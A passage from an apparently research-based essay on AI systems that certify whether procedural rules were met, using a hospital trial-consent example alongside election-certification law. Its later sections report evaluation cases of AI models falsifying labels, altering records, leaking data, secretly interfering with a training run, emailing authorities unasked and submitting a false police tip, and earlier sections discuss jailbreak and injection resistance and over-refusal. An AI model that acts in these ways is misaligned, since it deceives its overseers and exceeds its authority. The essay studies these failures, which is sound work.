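Fine-tuning did best when the examples of forbidden requests were varied, while Circuit Breakers did best when they were not. Fine-tuning mainly altered the model's activations near the end of a prompt, whereas Circuit Breakers altered them throughout. Yunis and colleagues think this may be why Circuit Breakers resisted adversarial prompts better. However, Circuit Breakers was much harder to tune.

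Later work has extended the idea to models that process images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) changes a model's internal activations so that it refuses questions outside the permitted scope. This method led to more of these refusals than fine-tuning did in 41 of 48 settings.

These methods define a job by its subject or task, so they are a poor fit for attestation. "Was there a 24-hour gap?" and "Is she well enough for this trial?" concern the same patient and file. Developers could train a model on such pairs to answer the first question and refuse the second, and Yunis and colleagues did restrict a model to summarising only news. But people can disguise a forbidden question as a permitted one. Lei and colleagues built some of their disguised questions from the assistant's refusal message, and told the assistant that refusing would break an audit. Even if the model refused every forbidden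 question, a patient's story could still influence its verdict on her form.

### Ranking the hospital above the nurse and the file

An attestor receives instructions from several sources. The hospital sets the rules, a nurse types requests, and the patient's file may contain text that looks like an instruction. Developers train models to rank these sources so that the hospital's rules take priority.

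Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define OpenAI's ranking mathematically. It runs from the system message through the developer and the user to the output of tools, such as a retrieved file. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of source i, starting with the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

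Suppose the hospital tells the system to report a verdict and the two times, and to give no opinion on the patient. If a nurse asks for a table, the system should produce one, because it can do so while following the hospital's instructions. If she asks whether the patient is too frail, the system should ignore the request, because any answer would be an opinion on the patient.

The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could check whether the model obeyed. During training, a second model wrote, tested and revised messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when the program found that it had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction.

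Training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. People paid to break the model's rules succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. A second model that checked the replies reduced their success rate to 7.1%. Performance on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%, which would matter if a software vendor wrote the system message and the hospital wrote the developer message.

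*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found overall compliance rates from 32.9% to 97.8%. When a user's request conflicted with the system's rules, models followed the rules 84.6% of the time on average. When an instruction in a tool's output conflicted with the user's request, they followed the user only 69.6% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every such instruction, so the averages don't show what the best models can do.

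An attestor must report fully and accurately, and the models did this less reliably than they stayed within permitted topics and opinions, which they did in 93.8% of cases. When a user asked them to leave out details that the system required in a report, they kept the details only 68.7% of the time. When a tool's output contained instructions to misreport information, they resisted in 45.4% of cases. A model could therefore refuse to discuss a patient's frailty but still omit the time of her signature because someone asked it to. Stronger wording helps, at least against users' attempts to override the rules. On one set of rules, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message also included an instruction to ignore such attempts.

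Most rankings have only a few levels. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), existing methods rank a message by its role, such as system, user or tool, and fix the list of roles during training. A hospital might want more levels, so that a consultant's instructions rank above a trainee's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five ranks, which create ten pairs of sources that can conflict.

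Guo and colleagues left out ambiguous tasks, so their method, like CoPE's, trains on rules that need little interpretation.

A ranking determines whose instruction the model follows when instructions conflict, but not what "adequately" means. It also doesn't stop the hospital from changing the role by adding "use common sense with very ill patients" to its instructions. Developers also have to separate instructions in a file from information. If a patient writes "Do not enrol me, I have changed my mind" on her form, her sentence has the lowest rank as an instruction, but it is also evidence that she has withdrawn her consent. A model trained to disregard commands in files might disregard that evidence too.

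### Can training on narrow rules make a model worse?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating good judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, but mostly chooses judgment, partly because rules can fail in cases nobody foresaw. It likens Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to work without a rigid checklist.

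Training a model on a rule may also teach it something broader about itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't serve them. The model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then act that way in other situations. An attestor trained to ignore a frightened patient's note because fear isn't on the checklist might learn something similar.

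Experiments on narrow fine-tuning give this worry some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so what the model learned seems to have depended on the implied reason for writing it.

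That is only indirect evidence about attestors, because writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user is harmful and checking a deadline is not. Still, as a precaution, the training examples could show the attestor sending a frightened patient's note to a clinician while leaving it out of the verdict, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore the patient.

Training can also generalise too little. Anthropic reports that when improving its safety training after Claude 4, it was at first unsure which changes would help beyond the scenarios where it had caught bad behaviour.

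The best evidence on the other side comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained a model on tasks with very narrow, simple rules. This training made the model better at following safety policies too complicated for a short program to grade. With such a policy in its system message, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it remained helpful.

The same study contains a mild case of what Anthropic fears. When the team left out examples of harmless requests that only looked forbidden, the model refused too much, and its helpfulness score was 61% instead of 77%. Including those examples prevented most of the damage, but the trained model still scored slightly lower than the original on a measure of users' preferences. The team did not test for changes in character of the kind Betley and colleagues found.

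Some people also consider obedient models safer because a model with long-term goals might decide to undermine human oversight for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to do so. A reader describes this view in a comment on the LessWrong post of *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement. The announcement says that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and Anthropic uses them for a few high-stakes behaviours.

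A hospital mainly wants an attestor to be predictable, so the case for rules is stronger here than for a general assistant. The danger of training generalising badly also depends on what else the model does. An odd change in its character has few ways to cause harm if it only fills in certificates. But if it also talks to patients about their fears, the hospital should test those conversations again after training it on the checklist.

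### Code that has to earn its place

Training leaves the verdict with a model. Another approach is to give as many conditions as possible to ordinary code, which requires knowing which conditions code can settle. As Rhodes found, models are unreliable at sorting them. Rhodes's procedure, COVER, therefore uses the models' opinions only as nominations:

1. Several models label each condition, and the ones they all consider checkable go first.
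2. COVER generates a check for the condition. The check has named slots for facts and a rule, in code, that combines them.
3. COVER runs the check on sample records and applies four tests.
4. If the check passes, it replaces the language model that would otherwise interpret the condition, which Rhodes calls the judge. All other conditions still go to the judge.

The table gives the four tests, with examples of checks that would fail them at the hospital.

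| Test | Requirement | A check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The code does more than repeat an answer that a model put in a slot | "Pass if the explanation was adequate" |
| Groundedness | The facts come from fields that the AI agent under review cannot write | One that reads "patient understood", which the consent chatbot fills in |
| Sensitivity | Changing a fact can change the result | One that passes every record |
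| Invariance | Rewording a record leaves the result the same | One that accepts "signed on 4 March" but not "signature dated 4 March" |

Rhodes calls a field "attested" if the surrounding infrastructure produces it and the agent can't write it. COVER therefore rejects any check that reads the credit agent's "customer_consent_logged" field, which the agent fills in itself, and leaves the judge to decide whether the customer gave explicit consent. The bank could make part of the rule checkable by having customers press a button in its app, as long as the app recorded the press in a field the agent couldn't write. That would show that someone pressed the button, but not that the customer understood what it meant.

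Before settling on these tests, Rhodes tried accepting a check if its results matched those of a reference model. Checks that matched the model on one set of cases usually matched it on others, but close agreement was a poor guide to whether the condition was checkable, because code can copy a model's mistaken judgments as well as its correct ones.

Rhodes ran COVER on the credit agent's 73 conditions, using 36 invented records. COVER admitted checks for 20 of them, which removed 27.4% of the calls to the judge. Of those 20 conditions, 17 were really checkable, a precision of 85.0%. Relying on the models' unanimous opinion instead would have removed 56.2% of the calls, with a precision of 82.9%.

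COVER admitted three wrong conditions and unanimity seven, but COVER admitted only half as many conditions overall. On the half of the data that Rhodes had not used to choose the settings, COVER was right on 9 of 10 and unanimity on 17 of 19, nearly the same rate. COVER's overall accuracy of 85.0% is based on 20 conditions, and its 95% confidence interval, about 64% to 95%, includes the 67% accuracy that admitting all 73 conditions would have given. So the evidence that the four tests select better conditions is weak, although the ban on fields that the agent can write makes sense regardless of these results.

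COVER also can't certify that a check covers the whole rule. One of the credit agent's obligations had three parts, and the code tested only one. A hospital check could likewise confirm that staff sent the information sheet but omit the requirement to send it in the patient's language. Finding such a gap takes judgment because it requires comparing the code with the meaning of the rule.

Filling the slots can also involve hidden judgment. One check depended on whether the agent had given "restructuring advice". The code was trivial, but a model had to read the conversation and decide what counted as such advice. The model gave the same answer every time, so testing for consistency did not reveal the judgment.

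### Translating the rules into logic

The hospital could instead have people translate the whole rulebook into logic before any patient enrols. Cybersecurity teams already write rules about access in a form that software can enforce, and Chakrabarti and colleagues cite recent projects that do the same for AI agents. Part of the trial's rulebook might become:

valid = (signed − received ≥ 24 hours) ∧ (signer = patient) ∧ (potassium ≤ 5.5) ∧ adequate(explanation)

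The symbol ∧ means "and". Software can evaluate the first three conditions from the record, but "adequate(explanation)" still only names a judgment that a person has to make.

Three-valued logic can handle the gap without guesswork. True is 1, false is 0 and unknown is ½, and the whole formula takes the lowest value in it. If the patient's potassium is 6.1, the result is 0 whatever anyone thinks of the explanation. If the other conditions hold and nobody has assessed the explanation, the result is ½, and the certificate should read "undetermined".

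This design's structure makes it merits-invariant. The patient's diagnosis and her lack of other treatments don't appear in the formula, so they can't affect the result. Software can also find contradictions between rules before they cause trouble. If one rule required a signature before any blood test, and another required the potassium result before the patient signed, the software could show that no enrolment would satisfy both.

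The translators who turn the rulebook into a formula have to make the judgments. Suppose the rulebook says that staff must "give the patient the sheet and answer her questions at least 24 hours before she signs". If she asks another question an hour before signing, the translator has to decide whether answering it restarts the 24 hours. The programmers who coded the speed limit had to make similar choices. At least the hospital can publish the formula, and the ethics committee can correct it once for everyone.

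Someone also has to decide which parts of the rulebook belong in the formula. Rhodes points out that existing tools for enforcing rules on AI agents rely on people having already separated the checkable obligations from the rest. If a language model extracts the facts from free text, the patient's story becomes an input again, so the hospital would need to test the extraction separately.

### Reporting evidence without a verdict

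A model could also collect the evidence and let a person evaluate it, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave decisions to others. For the explanation of risks, the system might quote each passage in which the doctor mentioned a risk, each question the patient asked and each reply, without assessing whether the explanation was adequate.

This suits judgment conditions better than code does, because the clinician sees the patient's own words instead of a tick. But it divides the judgment between the clinician and whatever selects the passages. In a 40-page transcript, the most important line might be the patient asking whether she would lose her hospital bed if she refused. If the system leaves that line out, the clinician may reach a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. The clinician can easily catch a false quotation by searching the transcript, but an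 omission is harder to detect. When McCauley and colleagues had a user ask models to drop required details, some did, which shows that this risk is realistic.

The hospital can limit the system's selection by deciding in advance what it must report, such as every question the patient asked. It could also have someone read a random sample of full transcripts and record what the system missed. Both take time, and staff with many forms to process will be tempted to ask the system for a verdict instead.

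### One agreed question and one agreed answer

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose letting a model read everything but tell people almost nothing. The design is for parties who need a joint answer but don't want to show each other their data. They agree on a model, a prompt, the allowed inputs and the allowed answers. The model runs in an isolated environment and keeps no memory afterwards, and the parties can verify that the right model ran with the right prompt.

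In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. The model examines the company's code and database and may answer only YES or NO. The agreed prompt tells it to answer YES only if the business stores private data in a way that "would endanger the customer in case of compromise".

Keeping the answer short protects the company well, because a choice between two answers reveals at most one bit of information, and a choice among k answers at most log₂ k bits. Twenty questions with two possible answers each could still reveal up to 20 bits, so the parties should also limit how many questions anyone may ask.

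But the word "endanger" needs interpretation, including how likely the harm must be and whether embarrassment counts. The parties settle part of this when they agree on the prompt, and the model settles the rest in each case without giving reasons. The regulator receives what looks like a finding, but the secrecy that protects the business also hides how the model interpreted the word. The model is therefore arbitrating rather than attesting, which may be fair if both sides accept it in that role.

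A narrower prompt, such as "Answer YES if any password is stored unencrypted", would leave much less to interpret, although ordinary code might then do the job better. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct solutions. It succeeded more often at writing code to check them. Newer models should do better, but a company can't prove that a model will answer correctly in the way it can prove properties of a cryptographic protocol. Current hardware also makes the isolation difficult, and an outsider might learn something from how long the computation takes.

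The hospital could use such a system to protect patients' privacy. A trial's sponsor might want to know whether a patient had mentioned pressure from her family, without reading what she told her doctor. The hospital and the sponsor could agree on the question and allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". This would stop the model from adding an opinion about her frailty, but her frailty could still influence which answer it gave, because restricting the output doesn't control what affects the result, as the logical formula does. To check for such influence, the hospital would still have to change the patient's story and see whether the answer changed.

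## When the procedure was followed and the result is wrong

A well-built attestor can still certify an enrolment that nobody should allow. Suppose a patient meets every condition in the trial's rulebook, but her file shows that she takes a heart medicine that makes the trial drug dangerous. Researchers discovered the interaction after the ethics committee approved the rules, and nobody has updated them. Or suppose nine files from the same recruiting nurse contain identical heart traces, so at least eight must be copies. All nine pass because the checklist only requires each file to contain a trace.

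### Four responses

| Response | The dangerous medicine | The copied heart traces |
|---|---|---|
| Certify and say nothing | Issues the certificate | Issues nine certificates |
| Certify with a note | Adds that the file lists the medicine | Adds that the nine traces are identical |
| Refuse and escalate | Withholds the certificate and alerts a doctor | Withholds all nine and alerts the research office |
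| Act directly | Cancels the enrolment | Emails the police |

A system that certifies without comment stays within its role, because it only reports whether the listed conditions held. Acting directly is role drift. If the system cancels the enrolment, it has decided that this patient should not be in the trial, and if it emails the police, it has decided that the traces came from fraud and not, say, from a software fault that attached one file nine times.

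A note is harder to classify. Mentioning the heart medicine takes some judgment, since the system left out the vitamins that are also in the patient's file. But the note does not change the verdict, and the doctor can ignore it. The system stays in its role if it only reports a fact ("the file lists this medicine, which the checklist does not cover") without adding a conclusion ("this enrolment is unsafe").

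Passing the file to a doctor leaves the decision with a person, but withholding the certificate as well stops the enrolment for a reason that is not in the rules. A system does the same thing when it turns away a frail patient although the rules set no limit on frailty, even if the danger there is less obvious. Withholding the certificate is drift unless the hospital has given the system the power to hold a file.

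Whether a response is role drift is a separate question from whether it is right. Holding the file of a patient whom the drug might kill could be drift and also the best thing to do. In the worst form of drift, which the table leaves out, the system protects the patient by falsely reporting that she failed a condition. The doctor would have no reason to suspect that the verdict was based on something else.

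### The case for keeping to the role

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of strict role-keeping in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. An official who thinks an order is mistaken should object, but if the superior insists, the official should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Weber considered this a matter of honour and thought the whole administrative apparatus would collapse without it. He thought political leaders had the opposite duty, to take personal responsibility for what they do. Since Weber's official objects first, his view supports certifying with a note more than staying silent.

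Defenders of strict roles also value predictability. If the system issues certificates under published rules, a patient it turns down can see which rule she failed and appeal. If it also withholds certificates for reasons of its own, nobody can tell in advance who will get one. Strictness also exposes bad rules. A system that quietly turned away everyone on the heart medicine would protect those patients, but the ethics committee might never learn that its exclusion list had a gap. Another hospital using the same list with a less attentive system would enrol patients on the medicine.

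A third argument is that dividing responsibility works only if everyone knows who does what. The hospital employs a pharmacist to look for dangerous drug combinations. If she comes to believe that the attestor catches them, she may look less carefully, although it catches only the ones it happens to detect.

### The case against

People find certificates persuasive, whatever the small print. If the nurse forged the heart traces, nine clean certificates would help her reassure the trial's sponsor, and the attestor would have made the fraud more convincing than it would have been with no checks.

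The philosopher Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), attacks the idea that a role can excuse its holder. His best-known example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who beheaded the king. Applbaum's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People in a role describe their acts in the role's terms. Sanson did not kill a man, he carried out a sentence.
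2. The ordinary description stays true. Sanson did kill a man.
3. The people whom an act harms are owed a justification for it under the ordinary description.
4. So a role does not by itself permit what would be wrong without it. The institution that created the role has to be justifiable to the people it harms.

Even if an attestor "only certified the dates", the patient could not have received the drug without its certificate. Software is a poor candidate for blame, so this argument applies mainly to the hospital and the developers. They have a good answer if a pharmacist really does check each patient's medicines before the first dose, but not if the hospital cut the pharmacist's post because the certificates looked reassuring.

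Dividing a task can also encourage wrongdoing. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people asked AI agents for profitable misconduct more often than they asked human agents, and the AI agents complied more often. In their own study, people told an agent how much to prioritize profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls, and false reports could cost a charity money. As the title indicates, outside observers can limit the damage, so there is reason to let someone independent read what an obedient attestor certifies.

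A different objection comes from legal realism, the view that judges depart from the letter of the law for moral and political reasons. Such departures may help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance. If so, Posner and Saran argue, an AI judge's strict formalism endangers the rule of law. They see a possible example in their car accident case, where judges tended to avoid the state law that capped the injured woman's damages. The judges did so whether or not she was the more sympathetic party, which suggests they thought victims morally deserve full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps as unconstitutional.

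Posner and Saran make only a conditional claim, and their experiment cannot show whether the condition holds. The fourteen courts also differ from the judges in the experiment, because they struck down the caps openly and gave reasons. A judge who avoids a cap by picking the other state's law leaves the cap in place for the next plaintiff. An attestor poses less of a threat than an AI judge if a human judge reads its report and can still depart from the rule, but if the certificate takes effect automatically, no one can.

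### What models do when they find wrongdoing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative". In one example, set in a fictional pharmaceutical company, it emailed the American drug regulator about falsified safety data from a clinical trial. The testers had given it a broad role as part of the company's operations team and told it to act boldly on its values. Anthropic warned that such reports could go wrong if a model had incomplete or misleading information.

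Narrowing a model's task does not guarantee that the model will keep to it. *Why did my model do that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which a model only had to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main customer used the product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes improved the email as asked, sometimes refused, and sometimes added its concerns to it.

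*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a similar spread in a fraud scenario. The model was a general assistant on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. Marcus asked it to tell investors that $180,000 remained to distribute. The files showed a $35,000 payment to his personal account and a lawyer's instruction to send nothing before she approved the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, left the payment out of a reply to a suspicious investor, and removed it from the accounts, but refused to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found more evidence, and then warned the investors after Marcus had told it to stop.

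GPT-5.5 altered records that could have served as evidence in 13 of 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models, because they had refined the scenario on only some of them.

They also tested whether models would leak information from an AI company that was publishing a misleading safety result. The model was a team's assistant, again without a narrow role, and in the main case its instructions told it to do the right thing even when this was hard. Across 13 models and 260 runs, the models sent confidential information outside the company nine times (about 3%). This count excludes cases in which the model persuaded a person to send the information.

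These scenarios can't show how often models report innocent people, because Marcus was hiding a payment and the safety result was misleading. To measure that, testers would need files that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation, such as a payment the board approved in a document stored elsewhere.

### A narrow role and a false label

The most relevant experiment for attestation gave models a very narrow role. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused its operator's instructions, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to maintain a system for watching citizens. Another model then had to label each transcript by whether Sonnet had followed those instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

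The researchers varied only the sentence about how the labels would be used. When it stated that "non-compliant" transcripts would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When it stated that "compliant" transcripts would do so instead, a false label would itself have trained future models not to refuse, and the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same each time, so this is a clear failure of merits-invariance. In some cases the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that Sonnet had refused, then justified the false label by its consequences.

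GPT-5.5 gave the false label only 11.1% of the time under the first sentence. But the researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other companies' models might fail on other subjects. A hospital's attestor could be similarly inclined to certify falsely if its instructions mentioned that patients without a certificate would lose their last chance of treatment.

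Part of the problem was that the rule was loose enough for some models to reason that Sonnet had complied with Anthropic's principles, if not with its operator. When Lynch and colleagues specified that any refusal counted as non-compliant, whatever the motive, Mythos Preview's false labels fell to 6.7%, but it failed to return a usable label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused the task. Under the same stricter rule, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of attempts.

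The team also tried keeping the loose rule and adding an option to decline. The Claude models mostly declined, but they still gave false labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts and never gave the correct label. An attestor that declines is much safer for the hospital than one that lies. But if it declines whenever the true verdict would hurt a sympathetic patient, people will soon learn to infer a failing verdict when it declines.

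### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool.

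Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them.

The model had no evidence of anything, so this was not whistleblowing. Its role was not narrow either, since its task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. That explanation fits the incident with the paid database better than the one with the police form.

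The incidents show that these models can take consequential actions that nobody requested, but they do not show how often this happens. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or transcripts it had reviewed. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring works. A hospital can switch off an attestor's live internet access more permanently, since an attestor does not need to submit forms on other people's websites.

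### What the developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both prefer that a model refuse rather than take direct action. In the passages of OpenAI's Model Spec that Lynch and colleagues quote, a model should refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour and must not pursue additional goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI gives whistleblowing as an example. GPT-5.5 therefore broke one rule when it altered Marcus's accounts and another when it warned his investors.

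Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment. Claude may act as a conscientious objector, and should preferably raise concerns before starting a task. If departing from its instructions seems justified, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. Anthropic warns that a model can talk itself into an unusual action through a series of plausible steps. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic told Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgment was not yet good enough and society had no arrangements for such reports. Anthropic could therefore change this rule later, whereas OpenAI's rule puts enforcement outside the model's job.

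In the case of the copied heart traces, a system that alerted the research office and declined to certify would probably satisfy both approaches. The case of the dangerous medicine is less clear under OpenAI's rules. Nobody is doing anything illicit, so the rule against facilitating crime does not require the system to refuse, and the rule against additional goals might forbid it to. Anthropic's guidance would more readily allow the system to raise the danger and, if necessary, decline.

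### Does refusing need a threshold?

Refusing to certify a file and escalating it seems to avoid both blind certification and vigilantism, but the system still has to decide how likely and how serious a problem must be before it holds a file. Most long files contain something odd, such as a misspelt name or an unusual dose, and holding all of them would stop the trial.

The rule for accepting possible impostors works here too. If q is the probability that a file has a serious problem, H the cost of letting such a file through, and D the cost of delaying a sound one, holding is cheaper when

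q > D / (D + H)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 files are fraudulent, and the system flags nine of them along with 1% of the honest ones, about 100. Only 9 of its 109 flags, or 8%, are correct. If missing a fraud is 50 times as bad as delaying an honest file, the system should hold any file with more than about a 2% chance of fraud, which includes every flagged file. But if reporting an honest nurse to the police is as bad as missing a fraud, the chance of fraud must be above 50% to justify a report, so the system should not report a nurse because of a flag alone.

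This calculation bears on proposals to train models as whistleblowers. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems inside companies will see evidence of misconduct, and that developers could probably train them to investigate it and report in proportion to its strength. O'Reilly's *Whistle blowing models* raises the worry that false positives would harm people, including some who were merely curious or unconventional. Better training could reduce the false positives, but when fraud is rare, even a small error rate produces mostly false accusations.

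So refusing and escalating needs a threshold of wrongness, which depends on value judgments. The ethics committee can make some of these judgments in advance by setting the costs and listing triggers, such as any medicine the pharmacist has not approved. If a problem arises that nobody foresaw, the system still has to estimate q and decide whether the problem counts as serious. The hospital can authorise the system to make that judgment, but then the system is no longer purely an attestor.

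The hospital can at least limit this power. The system could send the doctor its full findings straight away, state which fact prompted the hold, and release the certificate after one working day unless the doctor extended the hold. But even a short hold can have the same effect as a rejection, for example if it starts on Friday afternoon and the trial closes to new patients that evening.

The arrangement also needs a rule for when the doctor reads the alert and tells the system to go ahead. In one run of the leak scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its concern with successive managers and accepted the answer when the company's leadership rejected the concern. After a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared, the model tried to email outside auditors. When the company's system blocked the email, the model gave a nervous junior researcher the evidence and drafted the question that she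 posted to other companies. In another scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project and had objected unsuccessfully to a training run. It interfered with the run in 19 of 20 tests, 11 times secretly. Both models had broad roles, but an attestor whose escalation fails could act similarly.

The hospital could let the system decline to issue a certificate in its own name and require the doctor to sign instead. The system would contact nobody else. That works for the dangerous medicine, because a named doctor takes responsibility for the risk. It works less well for the copied traces if the person who receives the alert is also involved in the fraud. For suspected fraud, the hospital should name a second recipient in advance, such as the sponsor's auditor, so that the system can send the alert there without deciding for itself whom to trust.

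## How law separates procedural tasks from decisions

American law has long separated ministerial duties, which an official must perform once certain conditions hold, from discretionary duties, which leave the official a choice. Public officials sometimes have to sign results they think are wrong, and this distinction determines when they may refuse. A clerk must issue a marriage licence to any couple who qualify and pay the fee, even if the clerk disapproves of the match. A parole board has discretion, so it may weigh a prisoner's remorse.

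In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the US Supreme Court described a ministerial duty as "a simple, definite duty, arising under conditions admitted or proved to exist". Under that definition, somebody has already established that the conditions exist. The hospital's attestor has a harder job because it must determine from a patient's file whether the conditions are met.

### Officials who must certify an election

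After an American election, local boards add up the returns from polling places and certify the totals. Michigan's constitution makes this the "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" of the board and each member, as quoted in a guide to the state's rules by the non-profit Protect Democracy (2026). Members must rely solely on official vote statements, so a member who has read about fraud online can't take that into account. When members certify the totals, they confirm what the returns show and do not vouch for the election.

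Congress wrote the same idea into federal law after January 2021, when Donald Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes from states that Trump had lost. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 limits the vice president's role in the count to "solely ministerial duties", with no power to settle disputes over electors. Kamala Harris held this limited role in January 2025, when she presided over the count that confirmed her own defeat. Under the Act, each state must certify its electors by a fixed date, candidates can challenge the certificate in court on a fast schedule, and Congress must accept the version that the courts uphold. An objection in Congress now needs the signatures of a fifth of each chamber, instead of one member from each, and can be made on only two grounds.

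Local officials have been less consistent. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify, and two of the three complied. That November, supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, missed the deadline and certified only after a judge ordered them to do so by the end of that day. Miller and Wilder (2024) discuss other disputes from that year, including one over the primary in three Pennsylvania counties. Those counties had certified totals that left out mail ballots in envelopes that voters had not dated, and a state court ordered them to include the ballots. Before the counties could do the arithmetic of adding up votes, someone had to decide whether an undated ballot counted as one.

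Julie Adams, a member of the election board in Fulton County, Georgia, refused to certify a primary in May 2024 after the county denied her voter lists and other records, according to Democracy Docket's *Georgia Election Officials Have a Duty to Certify Results, Judge Rules*. She then asked a court to declare that certifying was discretionary. Judge Robert McBurney ruled against her, writing that voters would be silenced if officials could "play investigator, prosecutor, jury, and judge" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). He ruled that officials must certify by the deadline and may not exclude votes even if they suspect error or fraud (Brumback, 2024, *Georgia county election officials must certify election results, judge rules*). An appeals panel agreed in July 2025 (Georgia Recorder, 2025).

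Adams's position had some basis, since people who sign certificates usually want to see the evidence first. But a board member acting on a private suspicion doesn't have to hear the other side or meet any standard of proof. Georgia's election code also provides for officials to report suspicions to the district attorney, which is close to certifying with a note.

The ruling is easier to accept because people with doubts can raise them elsewhere. Protect Democracy's guide to Pennsylvania (2026) explains that the returns there stay unofficial for five days while people can petition for a recount. If a recount or a court changes the totals, the county board must make the changes and then certify. In Michigan, a state senate race decided by 75 votes or fewer goes to an automatic recount after certification, so no board member has to judge whether the margin is suspicious. Protect Democracy's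 *Arizona Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026) describes a stricter timetable, under which the secretary of state must finish the statewide canvass by a fixed date even if a recount is pending.

States also warn officials against refusing to certify. Michigan's manual for county canvassers says that wilfully failing to perform the duty is a crime. The state's director of elections repeated the point to one county board in May 2024, after two members indicated that they might not certify (Protect Democracy, 2026). Yet refusals have continued. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, found that attempts to interfere persisted through the 2024 election cycle and came to focus on local races. In December 2026, local officials in Colorado declined to certify the midterms while saying that they had no proof of vulnerabilities (Hausmann, 2026).

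A state also has to avoid punishing voters for an official's refusal. Arizona adopted a rule that let the secretary of state complete the statewide results without the votes of any county that had refused to certify. A federal judge ruled against it in September 2024, partly because the state had other ways to get every vote counted on time (Votebeat, 2024). Likewise, if the hospital's attestor breaks down or declines to answer, the hospital should have a person check the file so that the patient doesn't lose her place.

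The narrow wording and the separate place for disputes would work for software too. Court orders and prosecutions work only on people, so the hospital would have to rely on testing the system and on someone who can correct its certificates.

### The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits or helping a judge apply the law. Companies that provide such systems must meet extra requirements, including human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify in any of four ways:

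- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or detecting duplicates.
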